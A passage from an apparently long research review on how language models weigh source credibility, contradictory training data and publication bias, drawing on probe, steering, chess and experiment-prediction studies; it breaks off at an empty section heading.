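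Slocum and colleagues also applied a truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most kinds of claim, the probe now tended to classify the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, which it mostly still classified as false. The truth direction that such a probe finds therefore tracks what the documents claim, as the third position would predict. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, still detected most of them, but not the most plausible ones. It may have relied on quirks in how the synthetic documents were written.

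### Authority in the prompt

In both of those studies, the source appeared in the training data. It can also appear in the prompt, alongside the claim. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave open models prompts containing claims that contradict common knowledge. Some prompts stated the claim confidently, such as "The grass is definitely purple", while others called it an unverified rumour. The models then completed a sentence about the colour of the grass. They followed the prompt much more often when it sounded authoritative.

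To find the representation behind this, Shih and colleagues took authoritative and doubtful prompts that stated the correct colour, averaged the activations for each kind separately, and took the difference. Because these prompts agreed with the model's memory, the resulting authority direction did not reflect a conflict between the two. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction to doubtful prompts about false colours raised the rate at which the model followed the prompts from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting it from authoritative prompts lowered the rate from 90 to 6 percent.

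Adding a large vector shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. So they also swapped the natural values along the direction between matching authoritative and doubtful prompts at eight layers, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They then measured how much the swap reduced the gap in how often the model followed the two groups of prompts. A score of 100 percent means that the model follows both groups equally often, and 200 percent means that the groups completely exchange behaviour. The swap scored 68 percent in Qwen, 56 in Llama and 30 in OLMo, while random directions scored close to zero. The authority direction therefore explains part of the effect, but swapping it produces well under half of a full exchange.

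The results were mixed on other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours removed only 9 percent of the difference, compared with 57 percent for a direction learned from materials. On questions about colours, the materials direction removed 21 percent, compared with 74 percent for the colours direction. But when they kept the materials direction and set its values from colour prompts, the swap removed 68 percent. Average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so little more than "high authority" or "low authority" seems to have carried over.

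In a further test, they transferred a direction between facts about countries and facts about US states. A probe using the transferred direction could tell authoritative prompts from doubtful ones almost perfectly, but swapping values along it hardly changed the model's answers at any layer. This suggests that the model represented the distinction without using it to answer. However, the test was weaker because it changed only one layer at a time, and Shih and colleagues had found with colours that swaps at a single layer have less effect than swaps at eight.

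They also found that the direction doesn't capture everything that influences the model's choice. Adding a second direction roughly doubled the effect of the swap on new colour questions, but second directions built from scrambled authority labels did at least as well. The second direction's influence evidently isn't specific to authority.

### Judging a source and copying it anyway

Ideally, a model that represents how reliable a source is would also act on it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether chat models do this. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available.

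The table gives error rates for fan fiction, paired with Britannica in the last two columns.

| Model | Repeats fan fiction when it is the only source | Answers wrongly when Britannica disagrees | Puts a fact from the fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

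These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates, which may not apply to current models. When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction disagreed, o3 nearly always preferred the encyclopedia, so it must have been able to tell them apart. But when it had only the fan fiction, it repeated the story's figure almost every time.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that every model could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its answer named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. On pairs of real news articles, it failed to give the right answer 24 percent of the time, mostly by answering "I don't know". When pressed, it usually identified the Reuters article as the more trustworthy. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that part of the problem lies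 in pretraining, where documents are unlabelled and a model has to infer their sources mostly from style.

### Why credibility matters in some experiments and not in others

Most of these results are compatible, because the experiments differ in what the source helped the network predict. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data, the label indicated whether a definition would agree with the answers to other questions. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the name of a famous institution didn't help, because every document supported the same claim regardless of its supposed author. The network may have learned earlier that some institutions are more reliable than others, but in this training it could reach the same loss by ignoring the names.

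Even a careful reader might pay little attention to credibility when so many documents agree. Suppose each source is right only 55 percent of the time and the sources err independently. If 100 of them agree on a claim that started at even odds, the odds in its favour rise to about 500 million to one, and better sources could add almost nothing. But a careful reader would suspect that 40,000 documents with the same odd message were not independent, and the model apparently did not allow for this.

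In the tests with prompts, copying from fan fiction doesn't show that a model has failed to represent the source. A text predictor has to continue the document it is given, and a story about an agency with a budget of $9.5 billion will most likely keep that figure, even if the predictor represents the story as fiction. Later training teaches a chat model to answer according to what is true in the world, which goes against what it learned from nearly all its text. The habit of continuing the document may also explain why the open models so often called grass purple, although no source should have been able to change their answer about its colour.

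The authority directions also show that a model can represent reliability in the same way across many subjects but connect it to its answers differently in each. Elhelo and colleagues found something similar for question formats, and Blum and colleagues' networks often stored facts separately for each language. If such connections develop subject by subject, a model could learn to discount drug companies' claims about drugs without becoming more careful about oil companies' claims about the climate.

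None of this establishes that language models keep authors and facts in separate parts. The chess network comes closest, because editing its estimate of the players changed how well it played while its moves stayed legal. A comparable test for language would add the authority direction to a prompt about purple grass, then have the model continue a different passage, such as a gardener's note about the lawn. If the model separates the author from the world, the edit should change how it continues the purple-grass prompt, but it should still describe the gardener's lawn as green.

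## Which answer a model favours when its sources contradict each other

A network that represents authors separately from facts could use its estimate of each author to decide between contradictory claims. But a network without such estimates would also favour, or assign a higher probability to, a claim that appears in more documents. Experiments with contradictory training data can help distinguish these cases, though the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure the preference.

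### One problem, two solutions

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems involving multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In the main corpora of his preprint's current version, each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marks which is which. In some corpora the errors are random, such as a wrong sign or coefficient at an arbitrary step. In others, the errors follow a consistent false rule, such as computing a × b as a × (b − 1), so that 10 × 5 is always 40.

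He expected models to favour whichever answer takes fewer bits to describe. Correct solutions follow from a few rules, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one. Models should therefore favour the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

The preprint's first version, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, seemed to confirm this. Krestnikov trained models on corpora in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. Krestnikov then gave the models new problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and counted how often they favoured the correct one. In models with 3.5 million parameters, this pairwise accuracy was 83.1 percent when the wrong solutions in the training data contained random errors and 47.2 percent when they followed a consistent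 false rule.

He also drew the errors from several false rules, picking one at random for each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose steadily with the number of rules, to 88.3 percent with ten. This looked like good evidence that a model favours correct answers when the errors are harder to compress.

### Why comparing pairs flatters the model

Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct, so it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If there is one possible false answer, it also gets 0.5, so the two tie and pairwise accuracy is 50 percent. If there are ten equally common false answers, each gets 0.05, so the correct answer wins every pair and pairwise accuracy is 100 percent, although the model still expects a wrong solution half the time. The correct answer would win every pair even if its probability were only 0.1, because each false answer would then get 0.09.

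The current version therefore uses a summed share, which compares the correct answer with all the possible false answers together:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each false answer)]

In the example this share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent, and it stays at 50 percent for any number of false answers. A share of 50 percent also minimises the prediction loss, because half the solutions in the corpus are wrong. A higher share means the model gives the truth more probability than its frequency in the corpus justifies.

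Under random errors, the models with 86 million parameters had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4 percent but a summed share of 59.0 percent. The summed share still shows a preference for the truth, but it is 9 points above chance instead of 37. Under the main consistent rules, models of every size showed no preference. On problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

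The summed share can also mislead, because a poorly trained model gives a little probability to each of many false answers, and these can add up to more than the probability of the correct one. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs with 2,764 possible substitutes for a name, even models trained on unaltered text scored below 6 percent, when they should have scored close to 100. Krestnikov therefore claims a preference for the truth at 86 million parameters, on two corpora, but makes no such claim for smaller models.

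### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The experiment with several false rules looks very different under the new measure.

| False rules per problem type | Pairwise accuracy in the first version | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The rising accuracy came from splitting the same probability among more false answers. The falling share isn't good evidence of the opposite effect, because these were the smallest models, for which the summed share tends to be too low. But the experiment no longer supports the idea that description length causes the preference, and Krestnikov now reports it as a negative result.

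A comparison with file compression failed for a similar reason. He measured how much better gzip, an ordinary compression program, compressed correct solutions than false ones. Across nine kinds of corpus, pairwise accuracy tended to be higher where this difference was larger (a rank correlation of 0.67). But adding false rules both makes the text more varied and inflates pairwise accuracy, so the two measures would rise together whatever the model preferred. When he used the summed share instead for the corpora with different numbers of rules, the correlation became negative, though with only five points it could be chance.

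He also tested a series of single false rules that took progressively longer to describe. The only consistent false rule over which models favoured the truth was one at the start of this series, against which the correct answer got a share of 55.6 percent. If description length explained that preference, it should have grown as the rules got longer, but it did not.

### When the wrong answer is predictable

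The best remaining evidence for the original idea comes from an experiment that made errors easier to predict without making them all follow one rule. A simple rule based on the problem's digits selected each wrong solution from a list of ten. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's summed share was 43.4 percent, compared with 54.9 percent when the errors were random.

The correct answer was still more likely than the false answer that the rule picked, with 65.1 percent of the probability the model gave to those two. Together these figures imply that the picked answer got roughly 40 percent of the probability the model gave to false answers, compared with about 10 percent if the model had learned nothing about the rule. When the rule depended on more digits, the models learned it less well, and the correct answer's summed share rose back to about 50 percent.

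So errors seem to compete better with the truth when a model can predict them. However, the corpora differed in other ways, and Krestnikov hasn't found out why the share fell below 50 percent. Over the whole test set, without matching solutions for length, the share under random errors was 49.6 percent, which is no preference. A model that can't predict an error may also put probability on wrong answers that the measure doesn't count. That would raise the correct answer's share even if the model didn't prefer the truth.

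### Frequency and cross-checks

How often each answer appears matters a great deal. When a consistent false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions, the smallest models favoured it in 72 percent of pairs. With 80 percent of the solutions, they favoured it in 90 percent. (Pairwise accuracy is fair here, because each problem has only one false answer.)

Random errors affect a model's answers less than their frequency would suggest. In two runs at 86 million parameters, each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer 20 percent of the probability. The actual figure was 36.1 percent, so most of the probability still went to errors.

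Krestnikov also tested whether a model favours a false rule less when the text includes observations that conflict with it, as the calculation with laws linking facts would suggest. It made almost no difference to add such observations, for example a count of 50 items where the false rule would predict 40. The false rule always falls short by exactly the first number, so a model can learn that correction as one more rule.

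Checking the calculation backwards worked better. Under the false rule, 7 × 5 is 28, and dividing 28 by 5 gives 5.6 instead of 7. The size of the discrepancy varies from problem to problem, so no single correction accounts for it. Pairwise accuracy in the smallest models was 70.9 percent with such checks and 44.3 percent with the checking step removed. Results ranged from 95.8 percent for reversed arithmetic to 34.8 percent for tangent lines, and the effect was weaker in larger models. Krestnikov didn't measure the summed share here and declines to interpret the trend with size. Still, the results give some support to the view that contradictions expose a false system only when they are irregular.

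All these results come from one researcher's preprint and need replication, although he has released the data from more than 500 training runs. The models are small by current standards, and the largest, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, were trained on less than half of their dataset. Mathematics is also an unusually clean domain. In an invented world described in ordinary sentences, pairwise accuracy under random errors was only 57.7 percent, and that measure overstates the model's performance.

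### A vote without voters

The splitting that misled the first version can be useful when a model has to give an answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and ten false answers have 0.05 each, a model that always outputs its most likely answer will be right every time. This works even if the model gives the correct answer no more probability than its frequency in the sources and can't identify who wrote them.

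Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect in chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training text contained each game's moves and result but no ratings. They then varied the models' temperature. At temperature 1 a model picks each move as often as its probability implies, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely one.

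A model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players can't outperform the best of them at temperature 1 if every player is equally likely to face each position. Its move probabilities are an average of theirs, so its expected score is too. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the moves that the players choose most often. Suppose every player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. At temperature 1 the model also finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but at a temperature near zero it almost always does.

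At a temperature near zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. On average, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it raised it by more than 5. This fits the explanation that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

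The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than the best of those players. Zhang and colleagues found that these players varied less in their moves in common positions, so a majority vote among them would correct fewer mistakes. If every player made the same mistake 60 percent of the time, a model run at low temperature would make it every time and do worse than any of them. Where a model does outperform its players, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and do not claim that it shows new abstract reasoning.

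Estimating the author can still matter, as the skill vector in Karvonen's chess network showed. If a model estimates that the players it is predicting are all weak, choosing the move most of them would make does little to improve its play.

### When most authors are wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work from chess to facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about invented entities, written by simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. Only about a fifth of the experts gave the correct answer to a given question, but the others' errors were spread over many different answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20 percent.

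Voting fails if the authors who are wrong all give the same wrong answer, unless better-informed authors write more about the subject. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model learning from two experts can outperform both only if each expert tends to write more about the questions they answer better than the other.

Suppose one specialist is right 90 percent of the time about some subject, while nine other people are right 10 percent of the time and share a misconception. If all ten write equally often, false statements outnumber true ones by 8.2 to 1.8. If each person's chance of writing equals their accuracy, as in one of the experiments, true and false statements are equally common, and with fewer than nine others, true statements would be more common. The model still only has to count statements, because people have already weighted them by choosing to write more about what they know.

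In the experiment, experts knew either 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved the more the experts kept to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues present this as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but their procedure replaces unknown facts with random false ones, so it isn't clear that the experts shared the same errors.

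In a third experiment, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had to combine one expert's fact with another's, such as a person's birthplace and the language spoken there. No expert knew both, and the experts made no errors. The model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on common answers. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. It had learned nearly all the individual facts. Combining facts from different authors is part of what a shared model of the world would allow, but it doesn't require the model to represent the authors at all.

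### Newspapers over novels

When two contradictory claims appear equally often, frequency can't determine which one a model favours. To study this case, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, presented in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both sets, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version.

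| Style tested | Competing style | Tested style favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

Each detail had only one competitor, so these figures aren't inflated by competing answers splitting the probability between them. The model still preferred newspapers to novels when the test statements imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. The preference for newspapers over novels varied a good deal by subject, from 80 percent for birth dates to 55 percent for employers.

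One possible explanation is that formal text is easier to learn from. The model learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports even when nothing contradicted them. But Li and colleagues propose that models favour features that tend to appear in documents that agree with others, and they tested this with invented newspaper names.

For some people, additional neutral biographies supported the version given by one of two groups of newspapers. For the rest, each group's version appeared only once. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally often, the model showed almost no preference between the groups on the remaining people. As the support became more one-sided, the model increasingly favoured the group that was supported more often. The same happened when the source was always "Global News" and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, distinguished the two groups.

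The researchers could change the existing preference for newspapers in the same way. It disappeared when neutral documents supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when they supported the novel's version nine times as often as the newspaper's. Evidence about other people should not have had this effect if ease of learning were the whole explanation. However, the texts were synthetic, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment during pretraining.

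### Where counting is not enough

Counting answers is enough to explain the results for the chess models, the simulated experts with independent errors, and the specialists, as long as the specialists write enough. None of these results requires a model to represent its sources. Krestnikov's backward checks and the questions that combine two experts' facts require more than counting, because the model has to represent how facts fit together, but it still doesn't have to represent who wrote them.

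In Li and colleagues' ties, by contrast, the two versions appear equally often, so the preference has to come from something the model learned about the kind of source from other people's biographies. The preference therefore depends on the author in the sense defined earlier, but this doesn't show that the model represents the author separately. The source's style might only affect how strongly training stores a claim, as the source labels in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment seem to do.

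Like the truth directions, this preference tracks agreement with other documents. A model trained mostly on articles that exaggerate drugs' effects would therefore learn to favour those articles over the registry that reports the effects accurately.

A harder test would put a reliable source in the minority. Suppose newspapers are right 95 percent of the time and novels 60 percent, their errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the start. A single newspaper multiplies the odds of its answer by 19, and each novel multiplies the odds of the opposite answer by 1.5. A careful reader would therefore believe one newspaper against as many as seven novels, although a majority vote would favour the novels once there were two. A model that sided with the newspaper against five or six novels, on facts it had seen nowhere else, would have to be giving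 some sources more weight than others.

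## Whether models can infer what was never published

The publication filter is the hardest of the three hidden causes to learn because the best evidence about it is usually missing from the corpus. When a model favors one newspaper over several novels, by contrast, it is weighing documents that exist. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines a literature as having publication bias if a study's chance of appearing in it depends on the study's results. A journal that rejected half of all papers at random would make the record smaller but not misleading. To correct for a filter, a reader has to know how the chance of publication varies with the result.

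### Two worlds with the same published record

Scientists often summarise an experiment with a test statistic z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, use the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. The true effects in their example, measured in standard errors, follow a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of 1.

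In a second hypothetical world, effects are far larger, averaging 4.4 with a standard deviation of 3.8, and a journal publishes everything. The table compares 1,000 studies in the first world with 340 in the second.

| Result | Studies in the filtered world | Published in the filtered world | Studies in the unfiltered world, all published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant and negative | 18 | 18 | 18 |
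| Not significant | 733 | 73 | 73 |
| Significant and positive | 249 | 249 | 249 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 340 |

The two published records are identical, although the average effect is more than four times as large in the second world. If a model predicts only which of these three results an article reports, its loss is the same whichever world it represents.

The exact test statistics would distinguish the two worlds. In the filtered world, about 7 published results have a z between 1.66 and 1.96, and about 62 have a z between 1.96 and 2.26. In the unfiltered world, the counts are about 8 and 9. If chance errors follow a bell curve, no mixture of true effects can produce a sudden jump at 1.96, so the jump must come from the filter (or from authors who adjust their analyses to get past the threshold). A text predictor can match the jump without making this inference, by giving more probability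 to numbers just above 1.96.

### Recovering the filter from replications and small studies

Andrews and Kasy prove that statisticians can recover such a filter in two ways. One uses systematic replications, in which a team repeats a set of published experiments on new samples and reports every outcome. Suppose each replication is as large as the original. Without a filter, a significant original with an insignificant replication would be as common as the reverse. If the originals passed a filter and the replications didn't, then for any two results a and b

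(frequency of original b with replication a) ÷ (frequency of original a with replication b) = p(b) ÷ p(a)

where p(z) is the chance that a study with test statistic z gets into print. In their example, significant originals with insignificant replications would be ten times as common as the reverse.

Where no replications exist, Andrews and Kasy compare small, imprecise studies with large, precise ones on the same subject. Without a filter, the small studies' estimates should look like those of the large studies with extra noise. If insignificant results are missing among the small studies, a filter must have removed them. The method works only if the size of the true effect is unrelated to the study's precision, which Andrews and Kasy call a strong assumption. It would fail if researchers ran larger studies when they expected smaller effects.

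Both methods recover only the relative chances that different kinds of studies are published. If a journal published half as many studies of every kind, the proportions in print would stay the same. So the published record can show, for example, that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones, but not how many studies were never published.

| Literature | Data | How much likelier significant results are to appear | Effect of correcting for the filter |
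|---|---|---|---|
| Economics laboratory experiments | 18 studies | Over 30 times | Studies whose 95% confidence interval includes zero rise from 2 to 12 |
| Psychology laboratory experiments | 73 studies | Over 100 times | The same count rises from 11 to 45 |
| Minimum wages and employment | 1,000 estimates from 37 studies | About 3 times, for estimates showing job losses | The average effect falls by more than half |

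The psychology comparison is with results that miss even a looser 10 percent threshold. When Andrews and Kasy applied the method for small and large studies to the same economics and psychology experiments, they found slightly weaker filters. That agreement supports the estimates, but the factor of 30 for economics reflects the replication team's choices as well as the journals', because the team had picked the most important significant finding from each paper.

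A high rate of failed replications does not by itself show that a publication filter exists. Andrews and Kasy calculate that, without one, the share of significant results that replicate could range from 2.5 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on how large the true effects are. In the psychology data, 43 of 73 studies had a significant original result and an insignificant replication, compared with 8 of 18 in economics. Andrews and Kasy tentatively attribute this difference to smaller true effects in psychology, not a stronger filter. A model could therefore learn that many psychology findings fail to replicate without learning anything about what psychologists leave unpublished.

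### Filters that respond to the truth

The methods above assume that publication depends only on the reported result. In an earlier draft with the same title, Andrews and Kasy (2017) show what goes wrong if publication also depends on the true effect. This could happen if unreported results also influence researchers' decision to publish.

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and half of the drugs work. The companies publish every trial of a working drug but only one in ten trials of a useless one, regardless of the trial's result. The literature then contains 500 trials of working drugs and 50 of useless ones. It would look the same if the companies had tested only those 550 drugs and published everything. Exact test statistics and replications of the published trials can't distinguish the two cases, because they would be the same in both. Statisticians could still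 correct the individual published estimates, but they couldn't work out how many useless drugs the companies had tested.

It is also hard to separate the filter from the authors, because authors can filter results themselves. If a researcher runs two analyses and reports only the more significant one, the chance that the first appears depends on the result of the second, which in turn depends on the true effect. Andrews and Kasy don't try to distinguish researchers' decisions from journals', and the published numbers are often not enough to do so. A model that learned one combined rule for what authors write up and what editors accept would predict the literature as well as a model that learned the two separately.

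Researchers seem to make many of the decisions about what to publish before a journal is involved. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study by Franco and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments were never written up.

### Documents that escape the filter

A registry that includes results makes most of these assumptions unnecessary. The FDA's registry, for example, shows that companies published 97 percent of the positive antidepressant trials and 39 percent of the others, which shows both the direction and the size of the filter. Even a registry that lists only which trials took place shows how many were never published.

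Differences between venues also provide evidence. A journal commits to publishing a registered report before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports. If the two groups tested equally plausible hypotheses, positive results would be about 30 times as likely as negative ones to be published through the standard route. But researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and those writing standard papers have more freedom to choose a favorable analysis, so the factor of 30 doesn't measure the filter alone.

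A model can also learn from articles about publication bias that journals prefer significant results, but that doesn't show which drugs have unpublished failures.

### What a filter rule saves in bits

Even when the record contains enough evidence to identify the filter, training rewards a model for representing it only if doing so improves prediction. Suppose the 50 authors in the earlier example have no slants and each studies all 1,000 facts. They always publish a "yes" but publish a "no" only one time in five. Of the 50,000 possible reports, 30,000 appear.

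A predictor that expects each report to appear with probability 0.6 needs about 48,500 bits to encode which reports appear. If it knows which facts authors usually cover, it needs about 18,000, because only the rarely covered facts leave any uncertainty. A list of the usually covered facts takes 1,000 bits and is all the predictor needs. The list doesn't include the reason some facts get less coverage.

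A predictor with a filter rule doesn't need the list, because it already stores the answers and can derive from the rule that authors rarely publish on facts whose answer is "no". Replacing the list with the rule saves only the 1,000 bits the list takes up, about 3 percent of the total saving, so a network could easily do without the rule.

The result changes when fewer authors study each fact. The totals below include the bits needed to record the answers.

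| Authors who study each fact | No information about coverage | Separate list of often-covered facts | Filter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49,500 bits | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 5,670 | 3,620 | 2,810 |
| 1 | 1,360 | 1,750 | 1,360 |

The filter rule accounts for more than a quarter of the possible saving when five authors study each fact, but it saves nothing when only one does. With one author per fact, the record contains 500 "yes" reports and 100 "no" reports, and 400 facts are missing. A model can describe this as a world with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and a publication filter, or as a world where five in six answers are "yes" and authors skip facts at random. The two descriptions take the same number of bits, so prediction loss gives no basis for choosing between them. A filter rule is therefore most useful when several authors study each fact, but not so many that a separate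 list takes few bits.

The rule, unlike a list of coverage, also lets a model draw conclusions from missing reports. If five authors studied a new fact and none of them published, the answer must be "no". But the model has to know that they studied it. Suppose five authors each studied the same half of all new facts and nobody studied the rest. If a fact has no report and the model doesn't know whether it was studied, the probability of "no" is only 57 percent. A trial registry is valuable partly because it records what was studied.

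### Predicting experiments outside the training data

Much of the evidence about real models comes from asking them to predict experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers under each experimental condition, then compared the average answers between conditions to predict the effects. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were as good as or better than those of human forecasters.

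*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) reports a later version of this work, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain all of the model's success. It must have learned something about how people behave that carries over to new cases.

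This is weaker evidence about the publication filter than it might seem, because an experiment that was not yet public at the cutoff is different from one that its authors abandoned. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that predicted twice the true size of every effect would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, by a factor of about two according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the work in the newspaper taz.

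A model that learned from a filtered literature without correcting for the filter might well make this error. In Andrews and Kasy's example, the average z among published studies is about 2, twice the true average. But human forecasters also exaggerated, and simulated participants may respond more strongly than real ones for reasons unrelated to publishing. To connect the error to the filter, researchers would have to show that the error is larger in fields where journals reject more null results.

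Other tests have similar results and the same limitation. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. *The AI interviewer* reports that these replications reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, and that the effect sizes were distorted.

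Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested models on 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported about 78 percent accuracy. All of these experiments had passed the publication filter, so a model that represented only what economists publish could do as well as one that represented how people behave.

Training on raw data might reduce part of the problem. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*), which improved the models' predictions for studies they had not seen. An author's choice of which analysis to emphasise doesn't affect individual responses. But researchers still decide which experiments to run and which data to share, so the data may still be filtered.

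### Detecting findings that fail to replicate

If a model correctly predicted that a published finding would not replicate, it would have separated the world from the published record to some extent. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested for this with 14 studies that a large project had repeated with human participants. Nine had replicated and five had not. The researchers had four models generate 1,000 sets of answers for each study, and counted a finding as replicable if the simulated answers showed the original effect.

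They summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of findings marked replicable that really were) and recall (the share of replicable findings that the model marked as such). The best result they highlight is an F1 of 77 percent for Mistral 7B, on the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers.

The precision and recall published with that score imply that the model got 8 of the 11 studies right. Marking every study as replicable would have got 7 right and scored an F1 of 78 percent. The models rarely confirmed a finding that had failed to replicate, but some of them confirmed few findings of any kind. Llama 3 8B at its lowest temperature, for example, had perfect precision but found only 13 percent of the replicable effects. The human replications were also public well before these models existed, so reports of them may have been in the training data. Eleven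 studies are too few to show whether models recognise unreliable findings.

Exaggerated effects can also come from too little variation in a model's answers. In a study by Saynova and colleagues, simulated participants gave nearly identical answers at low temperatures. Standardised effect sizes divide a difference by the spread of the answers, so a tiny spread inflates them. At the two lowest temperatures, the researchers found 12 effects above 4, including one of 21.6, while no effect in the human replications or the original studies exceeded 2. So researchers can't conclude from exaggerated effects alone that a model has inherited publication bias.

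### Warnings about models used for science

Papers on publication bias in scientific uses of AI have so far offered more proposals than measurements. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36 percent from a published success rate of 92 percent to get a gap of 0.56. The gap covers only published hypotheses, so it doesn't measure what was never published. It could also be large without any publication filter, since weak effects and small samples also make replications fail.

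Chauhan then considers a system that retrieves papers, summarises them and has another model judge the result. Chauhan assumes that these steps exaggerate positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18. The factors are rough figures based on related research, and Chauhan acknowledges that nobody measured them on a working system. The most relevant research Chauhan cites is on summaries, by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden them. This shows that models tend to overstate published findings, but it doesn't show what they infer about unpublished ones.

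*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, give models only what was known at the start and ask for the probability of success. If the models had absorbed the literature's bias, they should be too optimistic about trials that failed. The paper reports no results. Optimism alone would not establish that bias as the cause, because a model might overestimate success for other reasons. The paper also usefully suggests checking whether models make larger errors in medical fields with stronger publication bias.

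In chemistry, Toniato and colleagues added failed reactions to a language model's training data and found that its predictions improved. The failures contained information that the successes didn't. That is a reason to publish failed reactions, but it isn't evidence that a model can infer them when they are missing.

### Reciting the bias and correcting for it

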